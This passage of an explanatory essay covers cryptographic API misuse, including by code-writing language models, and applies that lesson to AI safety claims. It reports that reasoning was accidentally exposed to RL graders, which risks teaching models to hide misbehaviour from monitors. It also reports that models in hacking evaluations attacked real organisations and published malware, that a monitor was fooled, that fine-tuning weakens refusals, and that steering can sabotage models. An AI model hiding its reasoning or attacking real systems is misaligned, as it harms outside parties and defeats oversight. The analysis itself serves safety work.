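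These overall rates include the prompts that encouraged insecure code, but the rates for neutral prompts were similar. A larger problem is that GPT-4o did the scoring. The researchers checked 210 of its judgments and found about 86 percent correct. Its list of 58 flaws is also very broad. One flaw is fixing a signature algorithm so that it is hard to change, although fixing the algorithm in advance protects a server from forged JWTs. Surprisingly, a small, older model had the best score. Longer programs give a judge more to criticise, which may explain some of the difference, but the study doesn't compare program lengths.

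None of the three studies measures whether developers who use a model release worse code than those who don't. In the password experiment by Jost and colleagues, participants who used Gemini did better.

The newest model in the three studies is GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since. Lu and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning mode and accepted its first answer, whereas coding agents can now run a program, read the errors and revise it. Such revision should eliminate most of the code that doesn't compile but less of the misuse, because a program with a constant key passes ordinary tests.

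### Better prompts and retrieved guidance

Asking for secure code helps some models more than others. In the CIPHER test, prompts that requested good practices lowered the pooled share of flawed programs only from 74.2 to 71.7 percent. The models often avoided the mistake mentioned in the prompt but made others. In the Java study, a general instruction to write secure, modern code more than halved GPT-5.5's misuse but made little difference to Llama's.

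Lu and colleagues also tried retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. Their collection had 2,954 passages, mostly from Java's official documentation, along with 20 secure code examples and descriptions of 13 common mistakes. The model received five passages with each task. The table shows the share of valid programs that still contained misuse.

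| What the model received with the task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| An instruction to write secure code | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Passages found by matching words | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Passages found by similarity of meaning (three methods) | 25.8–29.5% | 5.6–14.2% |
| Only descriptions of programming functions | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Only secure code examples | 21.4% | 10.5% |
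| Only descriptions of common mistakes | 29.5% | 0% |

The descriptions covered the same 13 kinds of mistake that the researchers used to score the programs, so the zero in the last row shows only that GPT-5.5 can follow a list of specific prohibitions. It doesn't show how the model would handle a mistake missing from the list. GPT-5.5 also produced valid code slightly less often with these descriptions (94.1 percent of attempts) than with code examples (100 percent).

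The code examples reduced misuse much more than the function descriptions did. The examples also helped Llama write valid programs, whereas official documentation made its code less likely to compile or use the right functions. The human participants had similar trouble turning documentation into code. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because the study covered only two models and 12 tasks.

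### Shifting a model's internal activations

Another method changes how the model processes a request instead of adding to the prompt. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, looked for a change to these numbers that would make secure choices more likely.

The researchers built 48,000 pairs of programs that differed in a single cryptographic choice, such as a random or a constant IV. They ran both programs in each pair through a model and subtracted the insecure program's average activations from the secure one's. The result is a vector, a list of numbers with a direction and a length. The vectors for some kinds of repair were at least 14 times as long as those for others, so the researchers scaled them all to the same length. They then looked for a single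 direction that most of the repairs shared.

While the model writes new code, the method, called CrypSteer, changes the activations at one layer of the model:

h′ = h + α·σ·v

Here h is the original activation, v is the shared direction with length 1, σ measures how much activations vary across programs, and α sets the strength. The prompt and the trained model stay the same.

The researchers tested five models: Llama 3.1 8B, CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. With α = 1, the share of programs that made the secure choice rose by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. Llama improved most, from 62.08 to 77.08 percent. The share that made the secure choice and also passed checks of syntax and required operations rose less, by 2.32 to 9.67 points. Doubling the strength to α = 2 lowered this second share for four of the five models.

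The direction seems to capture something general about secure code. When the researchers left one kind of mistake out of the calculation, the resulting direction still reduced that mistake overall in all five models. But "secure" has a narrow meaning here, because the test checks one choice at a time. A program that uses CBC instead of ECB passes the test for encryption modes, even though CBC alone does not detect tampering.

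All five models are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method works on the strongest ones. It also requires access to a model's activations. Someone who runs an open model can apply it, but a developer who uses a company's closed model would have to rely on that company to do so. Someone with the same access could also sabotage a model. Setting α = −1, which reverses the direction, lowered Llama's share of secure choices from 62.08 to 33.22 percent.

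## Whether developers or designers are at fault

A developer who pastes in an empty certificate check makes a mistake, but someone else designed the interface in which an empty method accepts every certificate. Security researchers disagree about whether the developer or the interface should change.

### Allies, enemies and users

Wurster and van Oorschot (2008), in *The Developer is the Enemy*, argued that application developers are not "reliable allies" in security, though they did not mean that developers are malicious. They wanted security engineers, who routinely ask how an attacker could get around a new protection, to ask the same about developers. If an interface offers a safe and an unsafe option, its designer should assume that some developers will choose the unsafe one.

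Wurster and van Oorschot's best example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Researchers had built many tools to help developers find these errors, but few were widely used. Changes to operating systems, such as refusing to run code from memory meant for data, had a much larger effect because most developers did not have to do anything. Wurster and van Oorschot therefore wanted experts to concentrate on the few libraries that many programs share. They also proposed compiler warnings that developers could not switch off.

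Matthew Green and Matthew Smith put the responsibility on designers. In a 2015 workshop, *Developers Are Users Too*, they proposed that designers treat ordinary developers, not cryptographers, as the main users of a cryptographic API. Their 2016 article, *Developers are Not the Enemy*, sets out ten principles, including that an API should be easy to learn, have safe defaults and respond to incorrect use with a visible error. According to *Don't forget your classics* (2021), these principles build on Joshua Bloch's 2006 advice about APIs in general.

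The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Like Green and Smith, Wurster and van Oorschot thought that the secure way to use a library should be the easiest, since developers tend to choose whichever library is easiest to use. The main difference is that Wurster and van Oorschot were more willing to compel developers.

Both papers reject the view that anyone who uses cryptography professionally must learn its conditions. Wurster and van Oorschot thought many security specialists held this view, but considered training every developer unrealistic. A graphic artist who edits a website's templates, for example, should not have to be a security expert. The case for training is that somebody has to choose the library, and that there are some conditions no library can enforce. A library cannot check whether an app should have encrypted a piece of data, or whether a public key really belongs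 to the person named beside it.

### What developers get stuck on

*Jumping Through Hoops* (Nadi, Krüger and colleagues, 2016) examined 100 of the most-viewed Stack Overflow questions about cryptography in Java, of which 93 were relevant. In 53 of these (57 percent), the person knew some cryptography but could not work out how to use the API. One developer called a method that encrypts part of a message and ignored the encrypted bytes it returned. Lack of cryptographic knowledge was the main obstacle in only 14 questions (15 percent), including one from someone who wanted to decrypt a SHA-256 digest.

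Nadi and colleagues also surveyed 11 people who had asked such questions. Ten had spent at least a few hours on the problem before posting. One had taken an online cryptography course and read two books on the subject but still found the API hard to use.

These results support Green and Smith but probably understate how much developers don't know, because people ask for help when their code fails, and a program that encrypts in ECB mode runs without error. For *From Struggle to Simplicity with a Usable and Secure API for Encryption* (2024), Firouzi, Mansuri and colleagues read 400 Stack Overflow posts about encryption with Java's standard library. Only 49 involved a problem with the mode of operation, but 127 used ECB, either explicitly or by default.

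### Removing the choices

NaCl (pronounced "salt") is a library that gives developers very few choices. Bernstein, Lange and Schwabe (2011), in *The security impact of a new cryptographic library*, explain how they designed it to avoid failures of earlier libraries such as OpenSSL. Its best-known function, crypto_box, takes a message, a nonce, the recipient's public key and the sender's private key. It then does the following:

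1. It combines the two keys into a shared secret, which the recipient can also compute from the matching pair.
2. It encrypts the message with a key derived from that secret.
3. It attaches an authentication tag.

Bernstein, van Gastel and colleagues (2014) note that NaCl has exactly one default combination of primitives for each job, so a developer cannot select ECB or leave out the authentication tag. The recipient's function returns the message only if the tag is correct. Green compared NaCl to an elevator that takes you where you want to go when you press a button (quoted in Bernstein, Janssen and colleagues, 2013).

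NaCl and its popular successor libsodium still leave two conditions to the developer, who must make sure that the public key belongs to the right person and must supply a fresh nonce. The nonce is 24 bytes long, which is enough for it to be chosen at random.

Google's Tink library manages nonces too. A developer requests a new key by naming a template such as AES128_GCM, and Tink returns a handle to a keyset, a collection of keys each labeled with its algorithm. The developer then uses the handle to get an AEAD object and passes it a message. Tink chooses the nonce and stores it with the ciphertext. Labeling each key with its algorithm also rules out the public-key attack on JSON Web Tokens.

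CrySL, a small language for describing the correct use of a library, leaves the existing API in place and adds rules that a program can check. For each class, a cryptographer specifies which calls to make, in what order and with what values. A rule for turning a password into a key can require at least 10,000 iterations and a random salt. To check the salt, the program looks for code that obtained it from a generator that another rule marks as secure. CogniCrypt, the detector that Wickert and colleagues ran on Java projects, uses CrySL rules to find misuse and can also use them to generate correct code from templates.

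### Five libraries and 256 developers

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested whether simpler libraries lead to safer code. They recruited 256 Python programmers from GitHub and assigned each to one of five libraries. Three were promoted as easy to use: cryptography.io, Keyczar (an earlier Google library) and PyNaCl, which gives Python programs access to libsodium. The other two, PyCrypto and M2Crypto, were not promoted this way.

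About 60 percent of the participants had to create a key, store it under a password and use the key to encrypt a text. The table shows how many made each error.

| Library | Participants | Weak cipher for the text | Weak mode for the text | Constant IV for the text | Home-made method of turning the password into a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 41 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 11 |
| M2Crypto | 20 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
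| cryptography.io | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Keyczar | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyNaCl | 29 | 0 | 0 | Not scored | 17 |

The simpler libraries eliminated the errors they were designed to prevent. In these tasks, the odds that a working solution was secure were 11 to 25 times as high with these libraries as with PyCrypto. PyNaCl's result is slightly inflated because its users had to supply a nonce, which the scoring did not count as a security choice.

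The last column shows what happened when a task went beyond what the library offered. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key, so 17 of its 29 users invented a method, often a single fast hash. The other participants, who had public-key tasks, ran into a similar problem with cryptography.io, which has a simple layer called "recipes" and a low-level one called "hazmat" (hazardous materials). Their tasks mostly required the low-level layer, where the library's security advantage over PyCrypto almost disappeared.

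Simplicity did not guarantee working code either. Keyczar's users produced only 23 working solutions, although 18 of them were secure. Its documentation was an 11-page report with a few abbreviated examples, and one participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." Keyczar users were about half as likely as PyCrypto users to finish the study. Outside a study, developers who give up on a secure library may well switch to an insecure one they can get to work.

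Code examples also affected security. When storing the key, 11 PyCrypto users chose the obsolete cipher DES, and nine of them cited blog or forum posts that contained insecure code.

In 78 of 396 working solutions (20 percent), the developer believed that insecure code was secure. This supports the case for training, since a developer who does not know the usage conditions cannot judge whether the code is secure. However, participants' backgrounds made much less difference than which library they used. Those who reported a background in security had about 1.6 times the odds of writing secure code, but this difference could be due to chance, and experience with Python had no noticeable effect. Self-reported background is a crude measure, though, and the study did not test the effect of teaching developers the specific conditions for their task.

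### Warnings, generated code and Tink

A library's maintainers can also help developers without changing its interface. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, modified PyCrypto to print a warning whenever a program used a weak cipher, hash function or mode. The warning showed the line of code, the risk and a safer replacement. In an experiment with 53 developers, eight of the 11 solutions that triggered a warning ended up secure. In the group without warnings, only one of 22 comparable solutions did.

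Eleven cases is a small sample, and the warnings appeared for only half of the insecure solutions in their group. For example, they did not cover constant IVs. They also recommended AES in counter mode, which does not detect tampering. A designer who puts advice into an API can therefore spread incomplete solutions as efficiently as good ones.

The best evidence on CrySL comes from a controlled experiment in which Krüger, Reif and colleagues gave 24 graduate students two Java tasks each, one with CogniCrypt and one without (*Securing Your Crypto-API Usage Through Tool Support*).

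| Result | With CogniCrypt | Without CogniCrypt |
|---|---|---|
| File encryption: code that ran | 12 of 13 | 6 of 11 |
| File encryption: full security score | 8 of 13 | 1 of 11 |
| TLS connection: code that ran | 10 of 11 | 2 of 13 |

The students mostly praised the code generator, but several found the misuse warnings confusing. Some of the researchers had helped create CogniCrypt. Eight of the original 32 students never ran the tool, even though the instructor had asked everyone to use it, and the researchers excluded them. These eight illustrate Wurster and van Oorschot's argument that developers will often ignore a tool they have to start themselves.

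The evidence for Tink is less direct because it comes from forum questions, which do not measure the security of finished programs. Firouzi and colleagues found that 106 of 400 posts about Java's standard library concerned initialization vectors. At that rate, about 19 of the 73 posts about Tink would have concerned them, but none did, and none concerned encryption modes. Tink therefore seems to have removed two common sources of confusion.

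### Objections to simple interfaces

Wurster and van Oorschot conceded that it is hard to find one option, or a small set of options, that suits everyone. Tink, for example, does not offer password-based encryption by default, and some developers asked on Stack Overflow how to do it. Acar and colleagues recommend that designers support a wider range of complete tasks, such as storing a key under a password, and make low-level functions easy to combine safely. This would help with common needs, but nobody can anticipate everything developers will want to do.

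Old formats are another obstacle, because a developer who has to read files from an old PHP program cannot choose a new format for them. Of the 400 Java posts, 59 concerned exchanging data with programs in other languages, and Tink users had similar trouble with C#. Firouzi and colleagues built their simplified library, SafEncrypt, on top of Java's standard one to make it compatible with existing programs. It supports the older CBC mode as well as AES-GCM. A library could limit the danger by offering an old format only for decryption, under a name that makes its purpose clear. This still carries some risk, since attackers on Samsung's phones exploited support for an old storage format.

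A simple interface can also hide a fault. One iPhone networking library, for example, left certificate checks off by default. If a library chooses AES-GCM nonces at random, its users may never learn that this limits how many times a key can safely be used. But a library's maintainers can also correct a hidden choice for everyone, as cURL's did with the name check.

Hidden details also make ordinary errors harder to diagnose. One Tink user saw only "decryption failed" when the program had encrypted and decrypted with different keys. But detailed messages can help attackers. In CBC mode, an attacker who can submit altered ciphertexts and learn whether the padding was valid can gradually decrypt a message. NaCl's designers deliberately ruled out this attack. A library could give developers more detail in a local test log without sending it to the other party.

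### Three questions about each failure

The dispute is easier to settle case by case. For each failure, the table gives an interface or design that would have prevented it, and shows whether the condition was clearly documented and whether those responsible could have noticed the violation.

| Failure | What would have prevented it | Clearly documented? | Noticeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3: repeated signing secret | A signing function that chooses the secret itself | Yes | Yes, part of each signature repeated |
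| eMudhra: one-byte private keys | An import function that rejects such keys | Yes | Yes, by testing the public keys |
| WEP: short IVs and an unkeyed checksum | A better standard, such as WPA2 | Partly | Yes, with expert review |
| WPA2: reset nonce counter | Installing each key only once | No, the standard called for reinstallation | Not in normal use |
| TLS 1.2 servers: repeated nonces | Computing the nonce, as in TLS 1.3 | Partly | Yes, by recording the nonces |
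| Samsung: nonces chosen by the caller | Ignoring the caller's nonce, as on the Galaxy S8 | Yes | Only by testing as an attacker would |
| OpenVPN: too much data under one key | Automatic key changes, as in WireGuard | Poorly | Only by counting the data |
| cURL: "true" disabled the name check | Treating 1 as 2, as cURL now does | Yes | Only with a certificate for the wrong name |
| JSON Web Tokens: public key used as a secret | Typed keys | Not before 2015 | Only by forging a token |
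| Java: ECB by default | A safer default | No | Yes, repeated blocks stayed visible |
| LinkedIn: fast, unsalted password hashes | A password hashing function | Yes | Yes, equal passwords had equal hashes |

A better design would have prevented every failure in the table, which supports Green and Smith's view. Better designs are easy to identify in hindsight, but most of these already exist, and several came from the people who had made the faulty product. It would be unreasonable to blame developers who followed the WEP or WPA2 standard.

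The case against developers is strongest for Sony, eMudhra and LinkedIn. Each company had ample resources, the usage condition it violated was well known, and a simple check would have revealed the violation. Developers are not always to blame when the documentation is clear, however. cURL's documentation explained the name-check setting, but the fault was mainly in the interface, which misled developers who were trying to be careful.

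LinkedIn's failure also shows the limits of better interfaces. A password hashing function helps only if a developer calls it, and few participants in the password experiments did so unless someone asked for secure storage. Training might help here too.

Many of the violations could be detected only by tests designed to find them, and a developer who does not know about an attack is unlikely to think of testing for it. Designers can sometimes solve this by making a violation break the program, as the designers of TLS 1.3 did for wrongly computed nonces. Nobody has found an equivalent for password storage, where logins work just as well with MD5 as with Argon2.

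## AI safety claims that depend on conditions others must keep

A claim that an AI system is safe can also depend on usage conditions, and the people who must keep those conditions are often not the people who make the claim. Suppose a company that trains an AI model reports that the model refuses nearly all requests for help with crimes. The result applies only to the model and setup that the company tested. Someone else who deploys the model may retrain it without noticing that the result no longer applies.

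| Claim | Condition | Who has to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning would reveal misbehaviour | Training never rewarded or penalised that reasoning | The AI developer |
| A test of hacking ability cannot harm outsiders | The model under test cannot reach the internet | The AI developer and any partner that runs the test |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Nobody has retrained it since the safety tests | The deployer |
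| Staff will catch the system's mistakes | Competent people supervise it | The deployer |

### Keeping a model's reasoning away from the grader

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can help researchers catch misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a stronger model on programming tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

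Whether a model's written reasoning reveals cheating depends on how the developer trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can read the reasoning and gives a low score when it mentions cheating, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. AI developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the grader. If they fail, nothing visibly breaks, which is also true when developers violate many cryptographic conditions.

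In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to grading code in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

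Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In one mildly reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well, so it was probably not hiding information in the exact wording. The test covered only mathematics, though, and could not detect thoughts the model had left out.

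Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) traces the accidental grading to several misconfigurations in the software behind the company's training environments. An environment is a set of tasks and a method of scoring them. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, but that figure covers all faults, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating.

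*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an earlier, separate error that showed graders the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of its training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood guesses that many teams built environments independently and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

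Redwood argues that someone could probably have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. If that error affected 8 percent of episodes, the chance that 100 random ones would include no affected episodes is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same inspection would have missed the smaller error at least 99 percent of the time.

In that article, Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a program that detects graded reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the mistake too. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

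OpenAI's evidence on harm is more extensive than Anthropic's. Its researchers found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The researchers repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on that measure.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that substantial harm was unlikely, but noted that these checks could miss a narrow effect. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those. They would make up about 15 in every million attempts (the review's own figure is ten times too high), too few to change the averages. But the training runs are so large that even this many penalties might teach the model to stop mentioning a desire for power. Redwood's reviewer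 estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the accidental grading had suppressed such remarks.

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model's reasoning matched its actions in one run but not in the other, which used a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. Two runs can't establish the cause, but a routine setting may matter, and developers may have no rule about it. Rogaway's theorem, by contrast, lists conditions sufficient for its conclusion.

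### Hacking tests with an open connection

Anthropic's tests of hacking ability depended on the model being unable to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models could reach it in some tests and had broken into the systems of three outside organisations.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Irregular, which had built the test environment, had left it connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. The models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, so that Anthropic could measure their full ability. Anthropic writes that running models without these filters is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately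 contained".

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

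Nobody noticed the three incidents at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, and it found the incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, according to a fuller account the company published after August. Staff found it while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident as severe. The January incident means the connection had been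 open, at least some of the time, for about half a year before anyone knew.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it later assigned more of the blame to the models' behaviour. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had relied on the connection being closed, and the model's own judgment was a poor substitute. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

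Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation and to monitor each run as it happens. It also asks them to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, whereas the description would then be false and may mislead the model.

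### Deployers who retrain a model

Some AI developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Deployers often fine-tune these models, training them further on examples from their own field. In the model cards that accompany its Llama models, Meta tells developers to carry out safety testing and tuning suited to their own application before deploying it. This usage condition is vague because it does not specify which tests to run or what score is good enough.

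Deployers have good reason to repeat the tests, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the new examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two ordinary collections of questions and answers, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. Both models complied substantially more often after fine-tuning on either collection. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this.

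Their results also suggest that a deployer who tests only one fine-tuned version of a model could get a misleadingly good or bad result. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Five versions of one model, trained on the same data with the same settings, complied with between 73 and 82 percent of the unsafe requests.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data weakened the safety training of three small models only modestly. Data they had built to weaken that training did so much more, although it too contained no dangerous questions or answers. A deployer therefore can't judge the risk just by checking whether the examples look safe.

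Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on medical data makes a model more or less safe. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), 1.6 percent of a Llama model's responses were unsafe, compared with 61.2 percent for UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data, and 4.8 percent for another medical version. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently improved safety in UltraMedical and reduced it in three other medical families. The two studies used different requests and may have tested different versions of UltraMedical. A fine-tuned model's safety score may therefore not reliably predict its behaviour in a different job.

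The best evidence on published fine-tuned models comes from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They used several sets of harmful requests to compare models on Hugging Face with the originals. The eight models compared with a small Llama scored 4.9 percentage points lower on safety on average, but one was the version of Llama from before its safety training, not a fine-tuned model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Four models based on Qwen showed no average loss. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some with weakened safety training, so these averages don't represent everything on the site.

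Scans have found cryptographic misuse in thousands of apps, but nobody appears to have measured yet how many AI deployers retest a model after fine-tuning it or follow the developer's other instructions. The studies of fine-tuning show what can happen when a deployer skips the tests, but not how often deployers skip them.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of these conditions into legal duties. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of these, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for loans.

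Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use that state their intended purpose, their tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must also describe how people should supervise the system, what maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to collect its logs. They must cover risks that could arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a provider can't assume that every deployer will use the system as intended. Java's cryptography documentation did not mention that "AES" alone meant ECB mode, so it would probably have failed a similar rule.

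Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to follow those instructions. They must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed could create certain serious risks, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

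Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26* and page on Article 13).

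The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline Parliament updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the requested standards had appeared by then. Until the rest appear, providers and deployers have little official detail on what "appropriate" measures or "necessary" competence mean. Once the duties apply, the logs could help investigators measure compliance.

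### The inference from cryptography

The rule for an AES-GCM nonce fits in one sentence, and anyone can check whether two nonces are equal, but developers still repeated them. Conditions on AI systems are usually much less precise. A deployer who wants to follow Meta's advice has to decide what counts as suitable testing, and an AI developer has no agreed limit on graded reasoning. If people often violate precise, documented conditions, they will probably violate vague ones at least as often.

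This is an argument by analogy, so it is only as strong as the similarity between the two fields. It supports two predictions, that violations will be common and that they will do harm, and an objection may weaken only one of them.

#### Fewer AI developers

Millions of programmers use cryptographic libraries, whereas only a few companies train the most capable AI models. These companies employ specialists who understand the conditions and can talk directly to the people who set them. They are therefore less like a freelancer who stores passwords in Base64 than like Sony or eMudhra, which had ample resources and still violated well-known conditions.

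Counting companies also underestimates how many people can make a mistake. Each company has many teams, which is how Redwood thinks the grading error arose. There are also far more deployers than AI developers. Han and Takahashi counted about 2,700 public models derived from four small open-weight models.

Having fewer developers changes how the harm is distributed. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of making a certain mistake, and 1,000 developers each serve 1,000 people, the mistake will almost always affect about 100,000 people. If one developer serves all million people, the mistake will usually affect nobody, but one time in ten it will affect everyone. The average is the same in both cases, but a long run without trouble is much weaker evidence of safety when there is only one developer.

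#### Models that the provider hosts

Many deployers use a model over the internet without having a copy of it, so the provider can enforce some conditions itself. It can run filters on every request, refuse certain kinds of fine-tuning, and correct a mistake for all its customers at once, as cURL's developers did with the name check. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. For these conditions, the inference is considerably weaker than for open-weight models.

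But hosting doesn't stop the provider from violating its own conditions. Providers made the grading errors, and Anthropic had deliberately turned its filters off for the hacking tests. A provider also can't see whether a deployer's staff read the system's output before they act on it. Even control over fine-tuning is incomplete, because screening the examples for harmful content would miss data like Wang and colleagues'.

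#### Counts that overstate the harm

Interception tests of certificate checks suggested that much of the misuse detectors find in apps may be harmless. The AI cases look similar so far. OpenAI found no measurable damage from its accidental grading. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed led to a break-in, although many of the others may never have had an open connection.

This objection substantially weakens the prediction of harm, but not the prediction that violations will be frequent. It is also harder to apply to AI. Researchers who suspect an app is vulnerable can test it by trying to intercept its traffic. They have no comparable test for whether a model has learned to leave something out of its reasoning, so a violation that seems harmless may have effects they can't yet measure.

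#### Tests instead of theorems

A cryptographic theorem's guarantee no longer holds when one of its conditions is violated, but AI developers rarely have such theorems. They mostly test the finished model, whose behaviour reflects any mistakes made during training. If accidental grading during training had made a model behave badly, a good test could detect the bad behaviour even if nobody knew about the grading. Several independent tests can also make up for one that fails. Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety argument did not rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which limited the consequences of the grading error.

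Tests, however, support a safety claim only if the developer has not trained the model to pass them, the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested, and the tests resemble real use. The April risk update concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research points out that this conclusion depends on how reliably the tests would have exposed a dangerous model. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal the misbehaviour seen in the hacking incidents. It had never run an exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the exercise was real.

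A theorem also helps people judge how serious a small violation is. A sender can use the bound for counter mode to calculate how much the risk grows if one key encrypts too much data, but no formula converts 8 percent of episodes into a level of risk. On balance, the lack of theorems strengthens the inference, because AI developers know less about which conditions matter and how much a violation increases the risk.

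### Which remedies carry over

The most effective remedy in cryptography was to remove the condition, as TLS 1.3 did by no longer letting developers choose the nonce. *Security Mindset* describes how its author, a security practitioner, spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of error impossible and found them for roughly 80 percent of the flaws in web applications. The author doubts that this approach suits AI research, because it usually restricts what developers can do, and researchers need freedom to experiment.

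That doubt applies more to new research than to routine production. An AI developer can design its training software so that graders never receive the reasoning, whichever team writes the task. Anthropic moved in this direction when it rebuilt its system, which now requires every environment to follow an agreed specification. A tester can put a model on a machine with no route to the internet, so that no one has to remember to close a connection. These measures enforce the condition in the interface, much as the simpler cryptographic libraries did.

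Nobody can enforce a condition this way once a model's weights are public, because the deployer controls all the software. The developer can still make the safe choice easier, for example by supplying a safety test to run after fine-tuning. The experiments on password storage suggest that many deployers would not run it unless someone asked them to. Article 26 may help because it gives deployers of high-risk systems a legal reason to ask.

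Limiting the damage from misuse is harder for AI developers to copy, because misuse-resistant encryption comes with a proof of how little a repeated nonce reveals. AI developers instead use several layers of protection, hoping that one will work if another fails, but nobody can prove how much protection remains after a failure. The layers can also fail together. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated the model's statements that it was in a simulation as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour.

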